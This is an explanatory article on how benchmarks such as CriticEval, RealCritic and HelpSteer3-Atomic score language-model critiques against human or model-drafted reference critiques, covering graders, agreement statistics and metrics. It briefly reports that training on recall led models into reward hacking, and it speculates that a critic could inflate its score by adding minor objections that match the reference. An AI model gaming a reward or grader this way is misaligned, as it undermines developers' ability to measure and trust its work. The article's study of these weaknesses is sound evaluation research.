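# Scoring model critiques against human reference critiques

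## What a reference critique is and why benchmarks use one

In research on large language models, a critique is free text about what is wrong with another text, such as an answer to a question, a scientific paper or a change to a program. It often also explains how to fix the problems. Developers want models that write good critiques mainly because a model can use a critique to improve its own work, and people can use one to supervise a system whose output they could not easily check alone. To measure how well models write critiques, several benchmarks (standard tests) compare a model's critique with a stored one that people wrote or edited, called the reference critique.

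### A worked case: how to make escargot

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a record in which a user asked, "How do I make escargot?" InternLM-7B, a small open model, replied only that the user should put the snails in a container under a damp cloth, or in a plastic bag, and leave them in the refrigerator overnight. According to a critique in the record, the reply does not answer the question, since escargot is a cooked dish, and it should have covered cleaning and preparing the snails, the ingredients, and the cooking. The record also contains a quality score for the reply (2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and a corrected version, a recipe with garlic butter and fifteen minutes in the oven.

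The reply about storing snails is the *response*. The *critic* is the model under test. It gets the question and the response, but not the stored critique, and writes its own critique. Each criticism in a critique is an *objection*, so "there are no ingredients" is one objection and "there are no cooking steps" is another. The stored critique is the *reference critique*, or reference, and its objections are the *listed* ones. The *grader*, usually another language model, compares the critic's text with the reference and gives a score.

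Even this short reference is a bit muddled. The critic writes in one clause that the user was not asking how to cook the snails, then in the next sentence criticizes the response for leaving out the cooking. A person can tell what the critic meant, but a grader has to compare other texts with this one as written.

### Why a critique has no answer key

The escargot response has many right critiques, whereas a school maths problem usually has one right answer. One critic might write a single sentence saying that the response is storage advice, not a recipe. Another might go through the missing steps one at a time. A third might object that the response never specifies whether the snails are alive, canned or already cooked, which determines whether a night in the refrigerator is any use. All of these critiques would be true, but they would have few words in common.

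*RealCritic* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) attributes the problem to the number of things a critique has to do. It should find the flaws, offer actionable advice, and be clear and consistent, and many different texts can meet each of these requirements.

Narrowing the task helps only somewhat. In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) had critics examine the explanations that models gave for their answers to multiple-choice questions. A critique had to name only the most significant flaw and assign it to one of eight kinds, such as incorrect information, incomplete reasoning or a misunderstanding of the question. In 91.9% of cases, at least two annotators chose a kind of flaw in common. This figure may overstate their agreement, because an annotator could pick more than one kind, and two people who both pick "incorrect information" may have different sentences in mind. Gu and colleagues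 acknowledge that the choice of the main flaw can be subjective.

Without an answer key, developers have scored critiques in four ways. They check a critique's verdict, check whether the critique leads to a better revision, ask a model to judge the critique unaided, or compare the critique with a reference.

### Checking the verdict

Many critiques end in a verdict, such as whether a solution is right or which of two responses is better. A verdict is easy to score, and CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark of reasoning tasks, treats a critique as good if its verdict is correct.

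Tang and colleagues tested this shortcut on critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote of solutions to 100 competition maths problems. Graduate students in scientific and technical fields compared each critique with the true solution. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all the critiques had a right verdict and a bad analysis, either because they missed the error or because they objected to a correct step. So about a third of the critiques that pass a verdict check should have failed. Tang and colleagues also counted 14.6% of critiques as good despite a wrong verdict. I would not rely on that figure, because in those cases the students checked only whether the analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that overlooked the error and consistently called the solution correct would have counted as good.

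The problem is worse when the verdict is a choice between two responses, because random guessing is right half the time. Generative reward models make this kind of choice. They critique two responses and pick the one they judge better, and their picks are used to train other models. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model comparing two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model picked the better answer, but it did so because that answer had more structure, and it described both as factually correct. The human critique had pointed out historical inaccuracies in the worse answer. The researchers estimate that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique.

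That estimate could count sound objections as flaws if the human had not raised them, because Wang and colleagues marked a critique as flawed when it was too unlike the human one. The students' reading of the maths critiques is cleaner evidence, though it covers only one model and one subject. The general complaint is now common among people who train reward models. *Judging the Justification* (2026) opens with it, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a right verdict by a reward for reasons that match human ones, so a lucky guess with bad reasons receives little reward.

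### Checking the revision

If a critique is meant to improve something, it can be judged by measuring the improvement, as RealCritic does. The critic gets a problem and a solution to it, goes through the solution step by step, and then writes a corrected solution. The score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer, and the critique itself is not graded directly.

The benchmark has 2,093 problems from eight existing test sets, five in mathematics and three of multiple-choice questions. About half of the starting solutions are correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. Of the six models in the main comparison, o1-mini scored highest at 65.6%, and GPT-4o scored 55.1%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored only 30.5%, so it must have turned at least 37 of the 95 correct solutions into wrong ones. A verdict check would have recorded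 those as wrong verdicts, but would not have shown that the critic replaced correct solutions with wrong ones.

The method needs tasks with a definite final answer, which rules out the escargot question and most of what people ask of chatbots. It also mixes two skills, because the same model writes the critique and the correction. A good critique can therefore score low if the correction is poor, and a model can score high by ignoring the given solution and solving the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues worried about this and wrote an automatic check for it, but left the check out of the regular procedure after a manual review of 100 critiques found that 98% followed the required form. That is weak evidence that the models relied on the given solutions, because a model that can solve the problem anyway can write a compliant critique around its own answer.

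### Asking a model to judge the critique unaided

The easiest way to grade a critique, called reference-free grading, is to show a grader the question, the response and the critique, and ask whether the critique is good. This works for any kind of text and needs no human writing.

But the grader then has to find an error itself to notice that a critique missed it. If the error is one that language models tend to overlook, the critic and the grader may well both miss it.

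Wang and colleagues tested how much a human reference critique helps a model judge other critiques. They used 49 critiques, which they had labelled as correct or incorrect, of response pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two responses and wrote their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the label on 36 of the 49 when it judged without a reference. When it instead measured how far each critique overlapped with the human one, it agreed on between 39 and 46, depending on how it measured overlap. Without a reference, GPT-5 mini agreed on 24 and GPT-4o mini on 13. GPT-4o mini's result is well below chance, which suggests a consistent bias in one direction.

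The result rests on only 49 critiques, and the same team made the labels and proposed the method. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger grader might need less help. Still, the result fits an earlier one on different data. In CriticEval, the correlation between GPT-4's critique scores and human ratings was 66 (where 100 is perfect) when GPT-4 had the reference and 47 when it did not.

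### Comparing with a reference

With a reference critique, the grader doesn't have to find a response's flaws itself. A person has already written that the escargot response lacks ingredients and cooking steps, so the grader only has to decide whether the critic wrote the same. The main argument for the method is that comparing two short critiques is easier than reviewing the response. Researchers still use it with much stronger graders. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training reward models on human critiques, uses GPT-5.5 to compare critiques with human feedback.

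A grader can turn the comparison into a number in two ways. It can read both texts and give the whole critique one score, as in CriticEval, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and sets the reference at 8. Or it can split both texts into single objections and decide whether each of the critic's objections makes the same point as one in the reference, which is called a *match*. EnGRICH matches objections against a fixed checklist of three to seven items, taken from the human feedback on each pair of responses. A single score lets the grader give a fatal flaw more weight than a trivial one, but it doesn't show which objections earned the points. Matching does show this, but in its simplest form it counts every objection the same.

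Matching yields three standard measures, which the escargot case can illustrate. Suppose the reference contains four objections: the response does not answer the question, and it lacks preparation steps, ingredients and cooking steps. Suppose also that a critic raises five objections. Three match the reference (preparation, ingredients and cooking). The other two are that the response does not specify whether the snails are alive or canned, and that it lacks serving instructions.

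- *Recall* is the share of listed objections that the critic also raised: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- *Precision* is the share of the critic's objections that count as right. If "right" means "matches a listed objection", it is 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one. With M matches, a objections from the critic and h in the reference, it comes to 2M / (a + h), here 6/9, or 0.67.

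F1 combines recall and precision because either one alone is easy to game. A critic that lists every fault it can think of will have high recall, and one that makes a single safe objection will often have perfect precision. In the test on 49 critiques, recall was the most accurate measure with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader (46 of 49). But Wang and colleagues chose F1 for training, partly because recall tended to lead to reward hacking, where a model collects reward without getting better at the task.

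Precision depends on what counts as a "right" objection. Both of the critic's extra objections are true of the response, so if "right" meant "true of the response", the same critique's precision would rise from 0.60 to 1.00 (5 of 5). A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition of "right" it uses.

The difference between those two numbers is the central difficulty of scoring against a reference. A reference records what somebody noticed and thought worth writing down, which may be less than what is wrong with the response. The gap is probably small for a three-line reply about snails, but it can be large for a long scientific paper. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and AI reviewers of the same papers flagged largely different paragraphs. A grader with only the human reviews would have to mark most of the AI reviewers' comments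 as wrong, whether or not they were sound.

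## How reference critiques are written and checked

If a reference critique contains a false objection, a critic loses points for not repeating it. If the reference leaves out a real flaw, a critic gets no credit for finding it. How much a score means therefore depends on who wrote the reference and whether and how it was checked for mistakes.

### A model drafts and people revise

For CriticEval, Lan and colleagues took about 100 inputs for each of nine tasks, from translation and chat to maths and code, and had models of very different strengths respond to them. GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models available, drafted three kinds of reference text: feedback on one response, comparisons of two responses, and corrections, which are rewritten responses. For maths and code, Lan and colleagues also gave it the correct answers, because responses to those tasks had proved hard to critique.

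Annotators from a crowdsourcing platform then revised the drafts, after several rounds of training. For the chat and question-answering tasks, they were urged to check facts online, since GPT-4 sometimes invented facts or missed false claims. In maths and code, they had to delete any mention of the correct answer, which a critic being tested would not have seen, and discard cases where the supposedly correct answer was wrong. Several annotators worked on each critique, and a supervisor merged their versions into one. Lan and colleagues then inspected a 5% sample themselves. If they found too many errors, the annotators had to revise their work until the error rate fell below a threshold.

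A 5% sample of the benchmark's 3,608 reference texts is about 180 texts. That is enough to notice careless annotators, but it leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected.

Lan and colleagues report average revision rates of 25.22% for feedback, 34.83% for comparisons and 48.37% for corrections, but they don't define these rates. They take the low rate for feedback to mean that annotators were more likely to accept it, which suggests that the rate is the share of drafts that annotators changed at all. If so, about three quarters of the feedback references are GPT-4-turbo's unedited text. If the rate instead measures how much of the text changed, GPT-4-turbo wrote about three quarters of an average feedback reference. Either way, GPT-4-turbo wrote most of the feedback that critics have to match, and it was later one of the critics.

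Benchmark critiques described as human-written or human-annotated are often model drafts that people edited. Even if the editing is careful, a model made the initial choice of what to object to.

One of the printed references critiques a response to a user who asked for a recipe for Koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and got a long, repetitive list of chopped vegetables. The reference has four numbered objections under the headings "Factual Error", "Relevance", "Intelligibility" and "Logical Error". The first two make nearly the same point, that the recipe is for some other dish, and the last two are both about the repetition. A person writing unaided would probably have made two objections, but a grader that counts objections would count four.

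Lan and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.79 among annotators, which they call solid agreement. This figure most likely describes the annotators' quality scores, since a correlation needs numbers and so can't describe how similar their critiques were. It is very close to the human level of 79.03 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) that the paper reports elsewhere for scoring critiques. Two people can both give a response 2 out of 7 for different flaws, so the 0.79 is weak evidence about whether a second team would have listed the same objections.

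### Why not write from scratch?

Lan and colleagues started from a model's draft because, in a trial, annotators who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes neglected obvious or severe problems, which fitted earlier findings from OpenAI. GPT-4's critiques were more comprehensive, though some of their content was wrong, and the researchers hoped people would remove the errors and keep the coverage.

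The other reason was money. Shepherd, an earlier project on models that write critiques, had paid about $8 for each critique. Writing 3,608 critiques would have taken 1,350 hours and, at that price, cost $28,864, which Lan and colleagues could not afford. But the estimate depends heavily on the wage. CriticEval's annotators earned about $5.69 an hour, and at that rate 1,350 hours would cost around $7,700. People who can write a good critique unaided may well charge more than people who edit one, so the true cost is probably between the two figures.

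The first reason also raises a doubt about editing drafts. If people overlook serious flaws when they write, they may also overlook them when they edit, and a draft that looks finished gives them less reason to search. Lan and colleagues admit that GPT-4's drafts inevitably influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat and question answering, and that the references may be worse as a result. They planned to replace references with critiques from newer models wherever those were better, which might well improve the references but would leave even less human work in them.

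Another of their printed examples shows how much people can miss with a finished critique in front of them. A user asked how to detail a car, which means cleaning it thoroughly inside and out. The response said to remove the fuel tank, strip out the interior, disassemble the engine and put everything back together in reverse order. A model's critique called this relevant and comprehensive, and suggested adding something about washing the car first and using microfiber towels. Three human raters gave that critique scores of 6, 5 and 4. At least some of them probably also missed that the response was about dismantling a car, since the scores are hard to explain otherwise. The raters were scoring a critique, not revising one, but an editor who gets a draft critique that misses a problem is in much the same position.

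### A model writes and people rate

An even cheaper approach is to have a model write the reference critiques and ask people whether they are good. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Critique of Critique* for MetaCritique, which scores critiques by breaking them into small pieces of information. They took 100 questions with flawed answers from the Shepherd data, covering reasoning, question answering, summarization and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). GPT-4 wrote a correct answer to each question and then a reference critique of the flawed answer.

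Two postgraduate students rated the reference critiques 6.56 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The correct answers got 6.51. The students had as much background as the researchers could give them, and they could search online. Ratings this high make it unlikely that the references had many obvious errors. But an average rating doesn't identify the bad objections, and nobody used the ratings to remove any. Raters also can't notice that an objection is missing unless they find the flaw themselves, just as a grader without a reference can't.

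In the same data, GPT-4's references contain more information than human critiques do. Sun and colleagues counted the smallest pieces of information that can stand on their own, and found an average of 3.31 in the human critiques in the Shepherd data, 7.02 in GPT-4's references and 8.10 in critiques from other models. A terse human critique would therefore tend to get low recall against a GPT-4 reference, even if everything in it were true and important. GPT-4 did not necessarily find twice as many problems, because a wordy critique can use several pieces of information to describe one flaw.

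A benchmark can be marked as having "human annotation" even if humans did not supply its reference critiques. Lan and colleagues marked MetaCritique this way when they compared CriticEval with other benchmarks, although its human annotators supplied ratings and true-or-false labels.

### People write and a model makes the checklist

The work can also go in the opposite order. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which trains reward models to give human-like reasons, the team made two sets of references, written as short lists.

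To build the larger set, HelpSteer3-Atomic, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and technology, and languages other than English. GPT-5 turned the human evaluators' explanations for each pair into checklists of specific problems. It had to merge duplicates and drop praise, vague remarks, and statements on which the evaluators contradicted each other. It could use the responses to make a vague remark concrete, but it could not add criticisms of its own. The researchers kept only cases with three to seven items, reasoning that much shorter or longer lists usually came from poor feedback. The average list has 4.37 items.

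They then inspected 93 random cases and found that the checklists faithfully reflected what the people had written. This is the right check for the splitting step, which could easily have distorted the feedback. But it doesn't detect an evaluator's mistakes about a response, which a faithful checklist would repeat.

The splitting can also discard good objections. In one of the published examples, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd", a minister who never existed, admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. The first response suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized". The second reports no knowledge of a Geoffrey Hurd and lists Howe's offices. One of the three human evaluators pointed out that Thatcher did have a minister called Douglas Hurd, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as "extraneous; not a critique of the responses". It also discarded a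 remark that Howe was the correct person, because it conflicted with another evaluator's comment. The final checklist has three items, all about the first response, and none mentions Douglas Hurd, so a critic that noticed that both responses had probably settled on the wrong man would have no item to match.

GPT-5 made no serious error here by its own rules, because the evaluator had stated a fact and left the objection implicit. Human feedback contains many remarks like this.

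The smaller set, CW-Atomic, covers creative writing, including fiction, essays, film reviews and popular science. Three annotators assessed each of 350 pairs of texts. The team removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, which left 207, and Gemini-3-Flash merged the three sets of notes into one list. Agreement among three people guards against one person's odd opinion. In one case, an article about a laser device called Oz presented the device as a person, "Professor Oz", cited the wrong journal and named a research institute that doesn't exist. Errors like these are easy to confirm and clearly belong on the list.

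But the filter removed the 41% of cases on which competent readers disagreed, and in creative writing those may be the hardest to critique. The remaining references are more trustworthy, but the test is probably easier than critiquing creative writing in general. Agreement on a case also doesn't guarantee that all three people endorsed every item on the merged list.

### Experts rate every objection

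All of these checks look at a sample, a whole critique or a whole case. The most thorough alternative is to have someone who knows the subject judge each objection separately. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this for peer review on a large scale in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They mainly wanted to compare human and AI reviewers, but they also measured how often human reviewers are wrong. Many benchmarks use human reviews as references without an estimate of this error rate.

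Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The papers cover the physical, biological and health sciences. For each paper, the journal had published the peer reviews, and the version of the manuscript that the reviewers saw was public. The researchers took the first-round reviews of up to three human reviewers and added reviews by three AI agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could read the supplementary files, run the code and search the web, but each could raise no more than five objections. The researchers split the human reviews into single objections by hand, following the reviewers' bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. This produced 2,960 objections in all.

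Forty-five scientists rated them, each working on papers that they felt qualified to judge. About half were faculty members, and the others were postdocs, doctoral students and researchers at institutes or companies. They spent 469 hours on it, which works out at roughly seven minutes per rating. Each objection went through up to three questions:

- Is it correct and clearly stated? The instructions were to answer "not correct" in case of "any slight doubt".
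- If so, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for instance) or so minor that the review would be better without it?
- If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence or reasoning?

The order matters, because an objection can be true and still not worth making. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the complaint irrelevant, because collaborations at CERN normally keep such material internal. Other objections failed at the first question. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models. Catching this mistake required a careful reading of the methods, and the expert pointed to the lines of the manuscript that described the correction.

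Three features of the design weaken the ratings somewhat. The scientists had no training session, so each decided alone how slight a doubt could be and still count. They also knew which reviews were AI-written, because the rating form labelled them. Finally, raters did not always have the expertise to judge the papers they were given. One accepted several objections to the same paper with the comment "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure", adding that the critique seemed reasonable.

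### How far the experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated everything, so 908 objections have two ratings. The two ratings agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases. Kim and colleagues also report two coefficients that correct for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is 0.28, which counts as only fair, while Gwet's AC1 is 0.82, which counts as almost perfect.

Both coefficients have the same form:

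(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Of the 908 objections, both scientists called 743 correct and 36 not correct, and they split on 129, so 88.9% of all ratings were "correct". Kappa's estimate is based on two people who answer at random but say "correct" that often. They would agree 0.889² + 0.111² = 80.3% of the time. The observed agreement of 85.8% is not much higher, so kappa is 0.055 / 0.197, or 0.28. AC1's estimate is based on the assumptions that people guess only on hard cases and that a lopsided split is a sign that few cases are hard. Chance agreement is then 2 × 0.889 × 0.111, or 19.7%, so AC1 is 0.661 / 0.803, or 0.82.

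Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa is known to drop when nearly all ratings fall into one category, even if people agree on almost everything. That is a fair reason to use AC1 to measure whether experts agree in general. But someone who wants to clean up a reference needs to know whether a second expert would agree that an objection is wrong. When one scientist rated an objection "not correct", the second concurred only about 36% of the time. This is well above the 11% expected by chance, but it means that most "not correct" ratings are one person's opinion.

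The results are worse for human objections, which benchmarks use as references. The last two figures in the lower rows of the table are derived from the published percentages and coefficients.

| Objections by | Rated twice | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Both "not correct" | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 | 36 | 129 |
| Human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 | about 11 | about 87 |
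| AI reviewers | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 | about 25 | about 42 |

When one scientist rejected an AI reviewer's objection, the other also rejected it more than half the time. For a human reviewer's objection, this happened about one time in five. One likely cause is that the AI agents had to state a claim and quote evidence for it, while human reviewers write as they please. In one of the human objections that Kim and colleagues print, the reviewer asks whether the author would advise using certain other methods from quantum chemistry. The question is useful, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for it to be correct.

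The scientists agreed less on significance, where they had three options to choose from and agreed in 59.9% of cases. A reference that lists only the important flaws therefore depends even more on whose judgement it follows.

### How often human reviewers are wrong

After rating the objections to a paper, each scientist named its best and worst human reviewers. On average, 92.3% of the best reviewer's objections were rated correct, compared with 79.1% of the worst reviewer's. This gap is partly due to the method, because scientists tend to rank a reviewer last after marking several of that reviewer's objections as wrong. The objections rated "not correct" also include some that were merely unclear. But even though these reviewers worked for some of the most selective journals in science, about one in five objections from the lowest-ranked reviewers was not rated correct. If a benchmark used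 such a review as its reference without checking it, a critic could only get full recall by repeating the review's mistakes.

The share of objections that passed all three questions with the top rating was much lower, at 48.2% for the best human reviewer and 36.2% for the worst. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, from this study and counted only human objections of this kind as listed. This filter removes most of the objections that a good critic should not have to repeat, but it may also remove some sound ones that one strict scientist doubted.

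### Why no check shows that a list is complete

Checking against a known correct answer is probably the best way to catch wrong objections, but such answers exist only for tasks like maths and code. Elsewhere, the strongest check is to have experts rate individual objections. Their ratings are reliable enough to estimate how many objections in a set are wrong, but much less reliable for deciding whether a particular one is. Dropping disputed cases also removes some errors, but it makes the test easier. A small inspection or an average rating can show that a set of references is sound overall, but it leaves most of the individual errors in place.

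None of these checks can show that a reference lists every flaw, because they cover only objections that somebody has already written. An expert can mark a bad objection as wrong, but the form has no line for a missing one. A reference could pass every check and still omit the worst flaw in the response.

To find what a critique missed, someone has to review the response again without seeing the first list. Peer review routinely does this by having several people review the same paper. In the *Nature* data, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first reviewer's objections, according to an automatic comparison that Kim and colleagues had calibrated on hand-labelled pairs. Some of the objections that the second reviewer didn't raise will have been wrong or trivial, but most human objections were correct, so one reviewer's list must usually omit much that another competent reader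 would find. Adding a third reviewer makes the list longer but doesn't show whether it is complete. The only flaws that can be identified for a benchmark independently of any critic are those recorded in some other way, such as software defects that programmers later fixed, and even these records include only the defects that somebody found.

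## One score for the whole critique, with the reference as anchor

CriticEval gives the whole critique a single score. It first appeared as *CRITICBENCH* (2024) but is unrelated to the CriticBench of reasoning tasks. All its scores date from 2024 and are for models of that time, such as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2.

### What the prompt asks for

GPT-4-turbo grades each critique, given the task, the response, the reference critique and the critique to be graded. The prompt labels the reference "high-quality" and puts "Score of 8" beside it. Under the heading "Very Important Detail!!!", the prompt tells the grader that it may go above 8 if it thinks the new critique is better than the reference, and that it must write out its comparison of the two before giving a score from 1 to 10.

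The printed prompts contain little other guidance. They don't describe a critique that deserves a 3 or a 6, specify whether missing an error is worse than reporting a false one, or define "better". To earn a 9 or a 10, a critique has to be judged better than the reference, which the prompt has just called high-quality.

Lan and colleagues put the reference at 8 to leave room for critics that do better, but the scale has only two points above the reference and seven below it. A critic that scores 10 on half the cases and 4 on the other half averages 7, which looks worse than a critic that only equals the reference every time.

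The anchor also varies from case to case. The reference for the escargot reply is one short paragraph, while the one for the Koldskål recipe has four objections with headings and a paragraph of advice. Both count as an 8, so brief critiques of equal merit will probably score higher against the first than the second.

Since the prompt leaves the criteria open, the best guide to them is what GPT-4-turbo wrote when it graded. In one case, a user asked for cool music from the 1920s, and a model suggested "King of the Jazz Band" and "In the Mood". According to the reference, "In the Mood" was a 1939 recording and "King of the Jazz Band" is not a recognizable song title. Qwen-72B-Chat's critique accepted both titles and asked for more background on them. It got a 2. This is the method at its best, because the critique is fluent and detailed, and a grader that didn't know the dates could easily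 have liked it. (The grader's explanation also complains that the critique would not improve "the translation's accuracy or fluency", although the task involved no translation.)

Another case compares two Chinese translations of a sentence about the composer Milhaud's suite for clarinet, violin and piano. Translation A mistranslated the clarinet as a flute. Translation B mistranslated it as a trombone and called the suite a quartet. InternLM-7B-Chat correctly preferred A, but it described the flute as a correct translation. Its critique got a 4, whereas a check of the verdict alone would have given it full marks. The grader, GPT-4-turbo, also faulted the critique for not noticing that A translates "jazz idioms" loosely. The reference doesn't mention this either, so the score can also reflect the grader's own objections.

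### How much the reference helps the grader

Lan and colleagues tested the grader on critiques written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, and two 13-billion-parameter models trained to write critiques, Auto-J and UltraCM. Three people rated each critique from 1 to 7. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between the grader's scores and the human ratings. This correlation measures how similarly two raters rank the same items, from −100 for the reverse order to 100 for the same order.

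GPT-4-turbo's correlation rose from 47.26 to 66.18 with the reference, which closed about 60% of the gap between the grader without it and a human rater (79.03). The appendix gives correlations of 62.90 on the benchmark's test set and 67.23 on its development set, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

The grader came closer to people on the other two kinds of text. It scored 70.27 on critiques that compare two responses, against 76.55 for people, and 82.10 on corrections, against 87.04. Corrections are probably easier to grade because a rewritten answer can be compared directly with a reference answer. The gap was largest for critiques of a single response, the kind that most of the later benchmarks score.

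Lan and colleagues conclude that the references let GPT-4 evaluate critiques "reliably". "More reliably" would be fairer, for two reasons besides the remaining gap. The first is that a rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. It would be the same if the grader scored every critique two points too low. The test therefore supports the grader's ranking of critiques, but it can't show that 8 is the right score for a reference, or that a critique with a 9 is better than the reference.

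The four critics also differed widely in quality. On the test set, GPT-4-turbo's critiques of single responses averaged 7.84, while those of the two 13-billion-parameter models averaged 4.21 and 4.12. A grader could get a respectable correlation just by telling the strong model's critiques from the weak ones. Ranking two good critiques is harder, and the overall correlation is weak evidence of how well the grader does it.

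One published example suggests how the reference helps. For the Koldskål response, a critic wrote only, "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." GPT-4 gave this critique an 8 without the reference and a 2 with it. Lan and colleagues reasonably consider the 8 too high. But GPT-4 had noticed the response's flaws even without the reference. Its explanation describes the dish correctly and notes that the listed ingredients are wrong and repetitive, yet it gave an 8 because the critique "directly addresses the main issue".

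In this case, the reference mainly changed the grader's standard for how much a critique should contain. This is less clearly a benefit than the usual one, that the grader doesn't have to find the flaws itself, because a longer reference sets a higher standard whether or not the extra content matters. The score of 2 looks harsh. The grader faulted the critique for not mentioning the wrong ingredients or the response's irrelevance to the request, but the critic's one sentence comes close to making both points. The grader seems to have penalized the critic twice because the reference's first two objections overlap.

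### Weak graders gain almost nothing

Adding the reference critique raised GPT-4-turbo's correlation by 18.92 points but GPT-3.5-turbo's by only 0.90. This suggests that comparing two critiques is itself hard, because otherwise the weaker model should have gained the most, since it had the most trouble finding flaws by itself.

Other models had similar trouble. InternLM2-20B-Chat was one of the better open critics of its time. Its critiques of single responses averaged 6.03, ahead of Claude-instant's 5.88 and GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.21. But it could hardly tell good critiques from bad ones. When it rated other models' critiques with the references in view, its ratings had a correlation of only 8.21 with people's on the test set and 5.18 on the development set.

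To grade with a reference, a model has to recognize the same objection in different words, decide how much a missing objection matters, and turn these judgments into a number. A small model may fail at any of these, lose track in a prompt that contains a task, a response and two critiques, or give nearly everything the same score, which would lower a rank correlation even if its reading were sound. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it does show that a reference doesn't make up for a weak grader. A developer who switches to a cheaper grader needs to test it against human ratings. The saving would have been small here, since evaluating one model on CriticEval's test set cost about $10.

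### Scores by task

GPT-4-turbo scored highest at critiquing single responses, with an average of 7.84, followed by GLM4 with 7.49 and Qwen-Max with 6.65. The table gives GPT-4-turbo's scores by task. Its last column shows how well ratings of critiques by all the models in *CRITICBENCH* correlated with human ratings, on average, when the models had the references.

| Task | GPT-4-turbo, critiques of one response | GPT-4-turbo, comparisons | Correlation with human ratings, average of all models |
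|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 7.88 | 8.19 | −2.93 |
| Chat | 8.54 | 8.60 | 1.80 |
| Question answering | 8.24 | 8.75 | 13.50 |
| Summaries | 7.86 | 8.01 | 0.54 |
| Harmlessness | 7.94 | 8.55 | 2.71 |
| Maths, solved in words | 7.76 | 7.82 | 19.63 |
| Maths, solved with a program | 7.74 | 8.05 | 22.73 |
| Code, with test results shown | 7.48 | 7.80 | 25.50 |
| Code, without test results | 7.12 | 6.58 | 24.38 |

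GPT-4-turbo scored above 8 on chat and question answering, so the grader rated its critiques higher than the references on average. This is odd, because the references are GPT-4-turbo's own drafts after people corrected them. Perhaps the editing made some drafts worse, or perhaps the grader gives higher scores to text that resembles its own. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because the same model drafted the references, wrote the critiques and graded them.

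The last column is low mainly because most of the models were much weaker than GPT-4-turbo, but the difference between tasks is still informative. Models' scores agreed with people's far more for critiques of maths and code (23.06 on average) than for the five other tasks (3.12). A critique either identifies a mistake in a calculation or doesn't, whereas with a chat reply, one rater may care most about a missing detail and another about the tone. So GPT-4-turbo's most impressive scores as a critic come from the tasks where scores are hardest to trust.

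The ranking of critics also depends on how good the responses are. GPT-4-turbo averaged 8.39 on low-quality responses, 8.08 on medium ones and 7.86 on high-quality ones, but only 6.07 on correct ones, where Claude-instant, ErnieBot Pro, Qwen-Max and GLM4 all beat it. When a response has little or nothing wrong with it, a good critique makes few criticisms, and a model that tends to find fault will probably report errors that aren't there. GPT-4-turbo's lead would have been smaller on a benchmark with more correct responses.

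### Length and common faults

Language models often prefer longer texts when they grade. Lan and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 scored longer critiques higher, and found no sign that it did when it had the references, which they describe as concise and precise.

This result is reassuring but not conclusive. If weaker models tend to ramble, the low quality of their critiques could hide a bonus for length. A cleaner test would pad a critique with empty sentences and grade both versions. The check also looks at the number of words, while the Koldskål case suggests that scores depend on the number of points. A critic could well raise its score by adding minor objections and suggestions that happen to be in the reference.

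The researchers also classified the faults in critiques. In critiques of single responses, the most common fault overall was failing to identify some of the errors. Lan, Zhang and colleagues list missed errors, missing suggestions and inaccurate criticism among the main causes of low quality. In comparisons, the most common fault was a poor analysis of how the two responses differ.

Lan and colleagues had the reference in front of them when they judged whether a critique had missed an error. A critic that leaves out two errors listed in the reference is counted as missing two, even if it found two others that the annotators overlooked. Because the reference determines most of what a critic can miss, it isn't surprising that missed errors are the most common failure. The finding may be true of critics in general, but this analysis would have produced a similar result for any critic whose objections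 differed from the reference's.

Lan and colleagues also had people write critiques for the test set and compared the faults in these critiques with those in GPT-4-turbo's. The figures are shares of all the faults found, so each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Critic | Missed errors | Missing or poor suggestions | Inaccurate criticism | All other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.99% | 18.71% | 32.20% | 31.12% |
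| People | 21.18% | 24.48% | 26.63% | 27.71% |

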